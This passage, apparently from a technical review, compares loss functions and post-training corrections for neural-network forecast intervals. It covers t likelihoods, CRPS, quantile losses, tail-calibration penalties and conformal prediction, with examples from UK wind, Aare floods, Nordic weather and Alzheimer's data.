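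In Pourkamali-Anaraki's paper, the second term of the printed slope of the loss has s² in the denominator, but it should be s³. Changing the units of the outcome would scale the two printed terms by different factors, which cannot happen in a correct slope. The loss itself is printed correctly, and training software normally computes slopes from the loss, so the error may not have affected the experiments.

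Extreme outcomes also have less effect on the location under the t likelihood. The slope of the loss with respect to the location is −(ν + 1)(y − μ) / (νs² + (y − μ)²), which shrinks towards zero for very large errors. If ν is 3 and the scale is 24, the slope for an error of 240 is only 39% as large as for an error of 24. This helps if the outcome is a faulty measurement. But storm peaks that the network could learn to predict also look like outliers early in training, so the t likelihood gives them little weight too.

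### What heavy tails cost

In the hidden-extremes example, the t distribution with the lowest average loss has about 2.2 degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.82. Its 90% interval is ±2.26, compared with ±4.01 for the Gaussian forecast. It is still 20% wider than the ±1.88 needed, because the outcomes do not follow a t distribution either.

Heavy tails make intervals at high nominal levels very wide. With ν = 3 degrees of freedom, the t factor rises from 2.35 at the 90% level to 12.9 at 99.9%, while the normal factor only doubles, from 1.645 to 3.29. That width is appropriate if the extremes are that large, but it depends strongly on ν, which the network has to learn from a few extreme outcomes. Raising ν from 3 to 4 lowers the 90% factor by 9%, to 2.13, and the 99.9% factor by a third, to 8.61.

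A t distribution with 2 or fewer degrees of freedom (ν) has infinite variance. Pourkamali-Anaraki's network only keeps ν above 1, which guarantees a finite mean but not a finite variance. When the variance is infinite, the prediction intervals are still finite, but checks that use the predicted standard deviation, such as the spread–skill plot, no longer work. The t distribution is also symmetric, so a river forecast that allows for very high flows has to allow for equally large errors on the low side.

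Hsia, Heyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Likelihood distributions*, tested a t likelihood in Bayesian neural networks. They fixed ν at 5 and chose the scale so that the t distribution had the same variance as the network's repeated predictions. At equal variance, a 90% interval from this t distribution is 5% narrower than one from a normal distribution. They show one forecast of German electricity demand in which the t intervals were narrower, and they found no visible effect on calibration. They do not report average widths, so this is weak evidence that the intervals were narrower in general.

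The evidence on accuracy is stronger. On electricity demand and power plant output, the t likelihood gave a significantly lower CRPS than the alternatives in 17 of 18 comparisons. On artificial data, the result depended on the number of cases. With 300 cases, the Gaussian likelihood had a significantly lower CRPS in 5 of 12 comparisons and the t likelihood in none. With 3,000 cases, the t likelihood was better in 10 of 12, including three of the four with normal noise. A better match to the noise cannot explain those three, so the t likelihood probably also made training easier.

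Hsia and colleagues found that performance was much worse with 2 degrees of freedom (ν), where the CRPS was 4.54 instead of 0.14. This result provides little evidence about heavy tails, because their formula multiplies the standard deviation by √((ν − 2)/ν). That factor is zero when ν is 2, so the scale shrank to the tiny constant they had added for numerical stability.

### Training with the CRPS

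A network can also keep the normal distribution and minimise the CRPS instead of the Gaussian NLL. Differentiating the CRPS of a normal forecast gives

- for the mean, 1 − 2Φ(z)
- for the standard deviation, 2φ(z) − 1/√π

The slope of the loss with respect to the standard deviation stays between −0.56 and 0.23, however extreme the outcome. The table compares how strongly one outcome raises the scale under each loss, relative to how strongly an outcome at the centre lowers it.

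| Error, in units of the predicted scale | Gaussian NLL | t likelihood, ν = 3 | CRPS, normal forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 24 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 99 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

The gradient of the loss with respect to the predicted mean does not shrink when the predicted variance is large. If the predicted standard deviations match the errors, calm days and storm days affect the predicted mean equally during training, as with β-NLL at β = 0.5. This weakens the feedback loop that slows learning about storms.

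CRPS training tends to give less dispersed forecasts than maximum likelihood, but not always. *Estimation of Accurate and Calibrated Uncertainties in Deterministic models* (2020) shows that for a single error ε, the variance with the lowest CRPS is ε²/log 2. This makes the standard deviation 20% larger than the error, whereas the Gaussian NLL would make them equal. If all errors were about the same size, CRPS training would therefore widen the intervals. It narrows them when a few large errors dominate the mean squared error. Buchweitz and colleagues proved that the CRPS penalises excess width more than insufficient width, so CRPS training can also make the intervals too narrow.

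The next table shows the best forecast of each kind in the hidden-extremes example, with its actual coverage in brackets.

| Forecast | 90% interval | 99% interval | 99.9% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, Gaussian NLL | ±4.01 (96.6%) | ±6.28 (97.4%) | ±8.03 (97.9%) |
| Normal, CRPS | ±1.81 (89.0%) | ±2.8 (95.7%) | ±3.6 (96.4%) |
| Student t, likelihood | ±2.26 (93.6%) | ±7.0 (97.6%) | ±19.9 (99.8%) |
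| Correct interval | ±1.88 | ±12.8 | ±23.3 |

CRPS training almost corrects the 90% interval, but it shrinks the 99.9% interval, which was already too narrow, to less than half its previous width. The t distribution improves both, although its 99% interval is still much too narrow.

Real temperature forecasts show a similar pattern. At an Alpine site studied by Gebetsberger and colleagues, the PIT histogram of a Gaussian regression had a hump in the middle. Training with the CRPS shrank the hump but added peaks near both ends, where the Gaussian tails did not fit. With a t distribution, the histogram was much flatter, whichever score was used for training.

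The CRPS applies to one outcome at a time. Roordink and Hess report that no alternative to maximum likelihood is widely accepted for several outcomes together, such as flows at neighbouring stations. The most studied candidate, the energy score, has no closed form and is not very sensitive to correlations between the outcomes.

### Training on quantiles

A quantile network predicts the ends of the interval directly, without assuming a shape. It minimises the pinball loss, which for a predicted quantile f at level q is

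- q × (y − f) if the outcome is above f
- (1 − q) × (f − y) if it is below

The slope depends only on which side of f the outcome falls. For the 95th percentile, each outcome above the prediction pushes the prediction up with a force of 0.95, and each outcome below pushes it down with a force of 0.05. The total forces balance when 5% of outcomes are above the prediction. A flood far above the predicted percentile therefore has the same effect as one just above it. In the hidden-extremes example, the 5th and 95th percentiles give the correct interval of ±1.88 if there are enough data.

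The interval score of the 90% interval is 20 times the sum of the pinball losses for these two percentiles. Quantile training therefore minimises the score that best suits someone who uses only that interval.

Extreme quantiles need far more data. The upper end of a 99.9% interval is the 99.95th percentile, which only one outcome in 2,000 exceeds. A training set of 10,000 days would contain about five such outcomes. If 500 of those days were storm days, there would be a 78% chance that none of them exceeded the 99.95th percentile for storm days, so the network would have almost no data to learn that percentile from. A t distribution can estimate such percentiles by extrapolating from less extreme outcomes, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumed shape.

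Brettin and Zanna's quantile network predicts no percentiles below the 5th or above the 95th, so it doesn't estimate how far outside that range an outcome might fall.

Quantile networks can also predict quantiles in the wrong order, such as a 90th percentile above the 95th. On one artificial dataset, this crossing affected more than 25% of Brettin and Zanna's test cases. Adding a penalty for crossing to the loss reduced the share to less than 3%. Another design made crossing impossible by adding up positive steps from one quantile to the next, but its predicted quantiles were less accurate.

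### Training for the tail: wind speeds in the UK

Developers can add a term for extreme outcomes to the loss, instead of changing how it treats all outcomes. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* tests this on three-day forecasts of wind speed at 124 UK weather stations. The researchers trained their models on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested them on the following 15 months. They counted winds above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the highest 2.5% of the training data, as extreme.

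They compared three kinds of model, each of which corrects the Met Office's ensemble of weather forecasts:

- **Linear regression:** predicts a normal distribution cut off at zero, with separate coefficients for four groups of stations.
- **Neural network:** predicts the same kind of distribution, but can learn nonlinear relationships.
- **Generative network:** turns random numbers into 250 possible wind speeds, without assuming a shape for their distribution.

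Trained with the CRPS alone, all three models were reasonably well calibrated overall but not for extreme winds. The linear regression's upper tail was too light, and the more flexible networks did not solve the problem. Each network was trained 100 times from different random starts, and all 100 generative networks were miscalibrated for extreme winds. Some of the 100 ordinary networks had reasonably good tails and others had very poor ones, yet their average CRPS was almost the same, so a developer who chose between them by CRPS could easily pick one with a poor tail.

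The researchers then added one of three terms to the CRPS. The first was overall miscalibration, measured as the average distance between the sorted PIT values and evenly spaced ones. The second was tail miscalibration, which applies the same measure to outcomes above the threshold. It first multiplies their excess PIT values by the occurrence ratio, so it reflects both how often extremes occur and how large they are. The third was the threshold-weighted CRPS. The researchers varied the weight on the added term, and the table shows the results for a weight of 5. Positive numbers are improvements over the same kind of model trained with the CRPS alone.

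| Model | Added term | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Overall miscalibration | −0.28% | −1.04% | +17% | −10% |
| | Tail miscalibration | −4.77% | −1.16% | −187% | +65% |
| | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.09% | +0.12% | −14% | +45% |
| Neural network | Overall miscalibration | −0.12% | −0.11% | +41% | −59% |
| | Tail miscalibration | −0.12% | −0.73% | −16% | +2% |
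| | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.11% | +0.28% | +10% | +49% |
| Generative network | Overall miscalibration | −0.02% | +0.26% | +15% | +33% |
| | Tail miscalibration | −0.98% | −2.03% | −42% | +57% |
| | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.15% | +0.43% | +1% | +49% |

The threshold-weighted CRPS gave the best trade-off. It reduced tail miscalibration by 45% to 49% in all three kinds of model and worsened the CRPS by at most 0.15%. The penalty on tail miscalibration improved the tails of the linear regression and the generative network more, but it also worsened overall performance more. It raised the linear regression's overall miscalibration by 187%, but from a small starting value, and the absolute increase was smaller than the reduction in tail miscalibration.

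The tail penalty also made the threshold-weighted CRPS worse in every model, even where tail calibration improved a lot. The penalty measures only whether the probabilities of extreme winds match their frequencies, so a model can reduce it by distinguishing less well between windy and calm days. The weighted score measures both calibration and how well the model distinguishes those days.

For the neural network, the tail penalty improved tail calibration by only 2% on average. It helped most when a network's tail had been badly miscalibrated, and it could slightly worsen calibration that was already good. Either added term made the 100 networks much more alike in the tail, which is useful to a developer who can train only one.

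In another test, the loss penalised errors in the predicted size of extreme winds but did not account for how often they occurred. The networks then moved so much probability above the threshold that they predicted far too many extremes. Overall calibration, tail calibration and the CRPS all got much worse. This happened for much the same reason that scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes rewards false alarms.

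The study does not report interval widths, but these methods are unlikely to narrow intervals. The linear regression needed a heavier tail, and the tail penalty left its forecasts slightly too wide overall. The results also concern fairly common strong winds, because the researchers did not have enough data for the higher thresholds they wanted to use.

### When do sharpness and calibration conflict?

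A model that can represent the true distribution of outcomes given the inputs, and has enough data to find it, does not face the trade-off between forecasting ordinary and extreme outcomes that the table of wind results suggests. The true distribution is calibrated both overall and in the tail, and it also has the best expected score. The miscalibration penalties are zero for that distribution, so adding them does not move the minimum.

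Calibration overall and calibration in the tail conflict when the model cannot represent the true distribution. The wind study shows this with simulated outcomes from a normal distribution with a known mean and a standard deviation of 1. The model can only mix two flawed forecasts. The "blurred" forecast, which shifts half of its probability by 1, up or down at random, is calibrated overall but not in the tail. The "lopsided" forecast is correct above the mean but twice as wide as it should be below it, so it is calibrated in the tail but not overall.

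The mixture with the best (lowest) log score, 1.52, gives the blurred forecast a weight of 72%. The blurred forecast alone scores 1.53 and the lopsided one 1.58. This mixture is calibrated neither overall nor in the tail. Penalising overall miscalibration moves the mixture towards the blurred forecast, while penalising tail miscalibration moves it towards the lopsided one. No weight makes the mixture calibrated both overall and in the tail, although the true distribution would be, with a score of 1.42.

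The same conflict arises for the normal forecasts in the hidden-extremes example, because one standard deviation sets the width of the interval at every nominal level. A network that outputs a mixture of two normal distributions could get both the 90% and the 99.9% interval right.

Too little data can cause a conflict even if the model could represent the true distribution. A more flexible distribution has more parameters to estimate from the same few extremes, so its estimates are noisier. This may be why, in experiments by Hsia and colleagues with 300 cases, the t likelihood never had a significantly better CRPS, even when the noise followed a t distribution. For a city with only ten storm days on record, a simple distribution with a slightly wrong shape may give better intervals than a flexible one.

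Correct intervals can be made narrower only with more informative inputs, such as a good rain forecast, and not with a better distribution or more data of the same kind.

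## Can the intervals be corrected after training?

If a 90% interval is too wide because the outcomes don't follow a normal distribution, it can be corrected with held-out data, without retraining the network. Correcting the intervals for a rare group is harder, because the usual methods apply the same rule to every forecast. Correcting a 99.9% interval takes either a lot of held-out data or an assumption about the tail of the distribution.

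### Multiplying every standard deviation by one factor

The simplest correction multiplies every predicted standard deviation by the same factor s. Levi and colleagues choose the factor that minimises the Gaussian NLL on held-out cases. Apart from terms that do not depend on s, the average loss is

log s + M / (2s²)

where M is the average squared normalised residual. The slope is 1/s − M/s³, which is zero when s² = M, so the best factor is the root mean square of the normalised residuals. The formula printed in the paper has the wrong sign in front of the second term, and minimising it would shrink every standard deviation to zero. The factors in the paper cannot have come from that formula.

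If every standard deviation a network predicts is twice the correct value, M is 0.25 and a factor of 0.5 corrects all the intervals. In the hidden-extremes example, M is already 1 because training matched the standard deviation to the errors, so the best factor is 1 and the 90% interval stays at ±4.01. With 1,000 held-out cases, the estimated factor would typically be off by about 0.1, depending on how many extremes the held-out data contained.

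In the visible-extremes example, M is 0.951 and the factor is 0.975. The intervals for extreme cases shrink only from ±100 to ±97.5, though ±16.45 would be enough. The intervals for ordinary cases, which were correct before, shrink to ±1.60 and cover 89.1% of outcomes.

Levi and colleagues tested the method on their road-scene object detector. The predicted standard deviations of its four outputs were too small, and the fitted factors were between 1.1 and 1.2. The ENCE, which measures the relative gap between predicted spread and actual error, fell from 13–25% across the four outputs to 5–8%. The method therefore works well when the standard deviations are wrong by a similar factor everywhere, although this experiment tested it only on intervals that were too narrow.

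### Relabelling the levels

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, correct the probabilities instead of the standard deviations:

1. For each held-out case, calculate the PIT value, the forecast's cumulative probability at the outcome.
2. For each level p, count the fraction of PIT values that are at most p.
3. Fit a curve R to these fractions that never decreases as p rises.
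4. In new forecasts, replace each cumulative probability F(y) with R(F(y)).

For example, if only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the predicted 95th percentile, that value becomes the 80th percentile.

In the hidden-extremes example, 95% of outcomes fall below 1.88, which is the 78th percentile of the Gaussian forecast. The method relabels the forecast's 22nd and 78th percentiles as the 5th and 95th, which gives the correct 90% interval of ±1.88. With enough data it would correct every other level too, because it doesn't assume a shape for the distribution. But a 99.9% interval would need far more held-out data, for the same reason that quantile training needs more training data at that level.

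The method does not fix the visible-extremes example because it applies the same curve to all inputs. It gives ordinary cases intervals of ±1.62 and extreme cases intervals of ±98.5. Marginal coverage is then exactly 90%, but the intervals for extreme cases are still six times too wide.

Kuleshov and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets, measuring calibration error as the sum of the squared gaps between stated and observed frequencies. For a Bayesian neural network, the error fell on all eight, from an average of 0.12 to 0.03. For a Bayesian linear regression, it fell on six and rose slightly on two. These figures measure only calibration, so they don't show whether the intervals became more useful.

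Kuleshov and Deshpande later let the correction depend on the forecast. They describe each forecast by nine of its quantiles and train a small second network to predict the distribution of outcomes from them. In the visible-extremes example, this network could learn that errors are typically about 10 when the predicted standard deviation is 61.

Kuleshov and Deshpande compared the two methods on deep ensembles using the pinball loss, which measures how accurate the quantiles are. Relabelling the levels increased the loss on five of eight datasets, while the newer method matched or improved on the original forecasts on all eight. Some of the newer method's largest gains elsewhere came with a much more accurate central prediction, so better widths alone do not explain them. The second network needs enough extreme cases to train on. Kuleshov and Deshpande held out at most 500 cases, which would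 include only about 25 extreme ones in the visible-extremes example.

### Conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction replaces the Gaussian multiplier of 1.645 with one taken from held-out errors. For an allowed error rate α, which is 0.1 for a 90% interval, the steps are:

1. Set aside n cases that the network has not seen in training.
2. For each of them, calculate the score |y − μ(x)| / σ(x), the size of the error in predicted standard deviations.
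3. Sort the scores and let q be the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For each new case, issue the interval from μ(x) − qσ(x) to μ(x) + qσ(x).

With 1,000 held-out cases, q is the 901st smallest score. In the hidden-extremes example, q is about 0.77, which narrows the interval from ±4.01 to ±1.88.

The method guarantees marginal coverage if the held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the probability that it is no larger than q is at least k/(n + 1). Here that is 901/1,001, or just over 90%. The guarantee does not depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the network.

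The coverage is an average over all the held-out sets the forecaster could have drawn. Pasche and colleagues give the distribution of coverage for a single set. At the 90% level, that coverage has a standard deviation of about one percentage point with 1,000 held-out cases and three points with 99.

The table shows the 90% intervals that each correction would give with plenty of held-out data.

| Correction | Hidden extremes | Visible extremes, ordinary cases | Visible extremes, extreme cases |
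|---|---|---|---|
| None | ±4.01 | ±1.645 | ±100 |
| One factor, fitted with the Gaussian NLL | ±4.01 | ±1.60 | ±97.5 |
| Relabelled levels | ±1.88 | ±1.62 | ±98.5 |
| Conformal, scaled errors | ±1.88 | ±1.62 | ±98.5 |
| Conformal, unscaled errors | ±1.88 | ±1.88 | ±1.88 |
| Conformal, scaled errors, each group separately | ±1.88 | ±1.645 | ±16.45 |

Scaling the errors leaves the network's intervals too wide for extreme cases, while leaving the errors unscaled gives every case the same width. Only correcting ordinary and extreme cases separately gives the right intervals for both, with a multiplier of 0.27 for extreme cases. In this example, the inputs identify which group a case belongs to, so a forecaster could form the groups from the predicted standard deviations.

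### Why the interval can become infinite

The new case has a 1/(n + 1) chance of having the largest score of all, and an interval that reaches only as far as the largest held-out score would then miss the outcome. If the allowed error rate α is below 1/(n + 1), that interval would miss too often. The rank k is then n + 1, but there are only n scores, so the method sets q to infinity.

For a 99.9% interval, α is 0.001, so n + 1 must be at least 1,000, which means the forecaster needs at least 999 held-out cases. With exactly 999, the interval depends entirely on the largest score. In the hidden-extremes example, the correct 99.9% interval is ±23.3, but the conformal interval would be narrower than ±20 for 10% of held-out sets and wider than ±31 for another 10%.

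Correcting the intervals separately for rare groups makes the shortage of held-out data worse. If storms occur on 5% of days, a 90% interval for storm days needs at least nine held-out storm days, or about half a year of data. A 99% interval needs more than five years of data, and a 99.9% interval needs about 55 years.

### Extrapolating the tail of the errors

Pasche and colleagues avoid infinite intervals by estimating how likely scores are beyond the largest one observed. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the scores above a high threshold u. In their simulations, u is the 95th percentile. The fitted distribution has a scale b and a shape ξ, which is larger for heavier tails. The score exceeded with probability α is then approximately

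q = u + (b/ξ) × ((0.05/α)^ξ − 1)

This estimate can be too low, so they use the upper end of a confidence interval for it. For a 99.9% prediction interval, they can take the upper end of a 99.95% confidence interval for the score's 99.95th percentile. If each of the two steps fails at most 0.05% of the time, the prediction interval fails at most about 0.1% of the time.

The hidden-extremes example shows how the extrapolation can become less accurate at higher confidence levels. Suppose the forecaster has plenty of data and chooses b and ξ to match the mean and variance of the errors above the threshold, a simpler method than the paper's. The formula then gives a 99.9% interval of ±24.8, close to the correct ±23.3. At 99.99% it gives ±37.5, but the correct interval is ±30.9. Using the upper confidence limit would widen both of the formula's intervals.

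In the paper's simulations with heavy-tailed noise, intervals based on the extrapolated value alone often covered too few outcomes when there was little held-out data. Adding the confidence limit nearly always brought average coverage up to the target. At less extreme levels, and when the noise was normal, the intervals covered more outcomes than necessary. With 1,000 held-out cases, only 50 scores lie above the threshold, and the recommended calculation ran into numerical problems in up to 85% of runs at the 99.999% level.

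Pasche and colleagues then applied the method to floods on the Aare in Bern. They used models that predict a high quantile of the next day's flow, and each interval ran from zero to that quantile plus a correction. They trained the models on data from 1939 to 1951, used the next ten years as held-out cases, and tested on the following 38 years.

River flow depends on the season, so the days are not exchangeable. The researchers therefore gave more weight to held-out days from a similar time of year. These weights average half their maximum, which roughly doubles the number of days needed for a finite interval. This is why classical conformal prediction still gave infinite 99.9% intervals with five years of held-out data, or more than 1,800 days.

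With ten years of held-out data, the classical method worked at the two lowest levels tested. At the next levels, its coverage was worse than the uncorrected forecasts' coverage, and at the two highest, its intervals were infinite. The new method gave finite intervals, and their coverage met the target for every model at all levels above 95%.

The evidence is weakest at 99.99%, where correct limits would be exceeded only 1.4 times on average in the test period. Limits with twice the allowed error rate would have a 23% chance of being exceeded at most once. The paper reports no average widths. In the test year it plots, the new 99.9% intervals were not much wider than the classical ones, and in some seasons they were narrower.

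The method replaces the classical guarantee with assumptions. Scores above the threshold must closely follow the Pareto distribution, and the confidence interval must be reliable. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes the coverage as asymptotic, meaning it approaches the target as the held-out data grow. Pasche and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage beyond the range of a finite dataset without further assumptions. Future data must also resemble the held-out data. Pasche and colleagues left out the years after 1999 because of a major change in the data, so a city using the method today would need held-out data from after 1999.

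### Error bars for neural weather models

Gopakumar, Oskarrson and colleagues (2024), in *Valid Error Bars for Neural Weather Models using Conformal Prediction*, applied split conformal prediction to a neural network that forecasts Nordic weather up to 57 hours ahead. One version, trained with the Gaussian NLL, predicted a mean and a standard deviation. Its 90% intervals covered only 74.6% of outcomes in September 2022. Correcting the intervals separately for every variable, location and lead time, using forecasts from September 2021, raised coverage to 91.1%.

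They also used unscaled errors to correct a version that predicted only a single value. Its coverage was practically the same, but its intervals were 18% wider on average. For sunlight at ground level, the unscaled errors gave wide intervals even at night, when the scaled errors gave very narrow ones. Some of the overall difference in width may come from the networks rather than the scaling, because the two versions had different training losses.

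The conformal correction that Asch and colleagues applied to AI weather models keeps adjusting the intervals as outcomes arrive, so it does not require exchangeable data. For a 90% interval, a miss increases the correction by 0.9 of a step and a hit reduces it by 0.1, so nine hits cancel one miss. As long as the correction stays within limits, the long-run share of misses must approach 10%. Average coverage came within one percentage point of the target in a few days, while the CRPS hardly changed.

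This guarantee applies to average coverage over time, not to individual storms. The correction tends to be smallest after a long run of observations inside the interval, so it may help little on the first day of a storm. Coverage of extremes still fell short. To improve it, Asch and colleagues suggest tracking a separate correction for each end of the interval, which would let the upper end rise without moving the lower end down.

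### Separate corrections for rare groups

Correcting each group separately has its own drawbacks. In *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) warn that protecting the most difficult group can widen the predictions for everyone. Their proposed method, based on random grouping, reduced differences in coverage between groups without making the predictions noticeably less precise, but it still guarantees only marginal coverage.

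*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares one correction for all patients with a separate correction for each group, using forecasts of brain measurements and test scores related to Alzheimer's disease. In 57 of 68 comparisons, intervals from at least one of these standard methods apparently contained the true value too rarely for a high-risk group. The abstract attributes all 57 failures to the correction for all patients, but according to the paper's comparison of methods, that correction failed for 44% of high-risk groups and separate corrections failed for 71%.

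A single correction for all patients is too small for a group with unusually large errors, however much data there is. Separate corrections for each group can fail because some groups have too few cases. When a group was too small, the researchers used its largest held-out score to avoid infinite intervals. This gives a coverage of n/(n + 1) for a group with n held-out cases, or 80% with four cases.

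They combined three changes to correct this. First, each group gets its own correction. Second, ten rounds of training and testing let almost every patient contribute a held-out score, which raised the typical number of held-out visits per group and forecast period from about 17 to 78. Third, a floor prevents any group's correction from falling below the one for all patients. The table shows coverage at the 90% level for three groups, with relative interval width in brackets.

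| High-risk group | One correction for all | Separate corrections | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the APOE4 risk gene | 86.7% (1.1) | 55.6% (0.8) | 91.1% (1.6) |
| Alzheimer's diagnosis | 89.1% (1.1) | 70.9% (1.0) | 90.9% (1.2) |
| More severe dementia | 82.5% (1.0) | 77.5% (1.0) | 90.0% (2.1) |

Each row is based on only 40 to 55 visits, so the figures could easily be off by four or five percentage points. Reusing the data also weakens the formal guarantee for 90% intervals to roughly 80%, although actual coverage was usually much higher. The 95% intervals still covered only 91% of outcomes for patients who carried the risk gene and had more severe dementia, a group with only about 12 held-out visits.

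Zhong and colleagues designed the floor for intervals that are too narrow, and it would prevent the correction needed in the visible-extremes example. The extreme cases there need a multiplier of 0.27, but the floor would keep it at the overall value of 1.62 and leave their intervals at ±98.5. A forecaster who suspects that a group's intervals are too wide has to let its multiplier fall below the overall one, which is safe only with enough held-out cases from that group.
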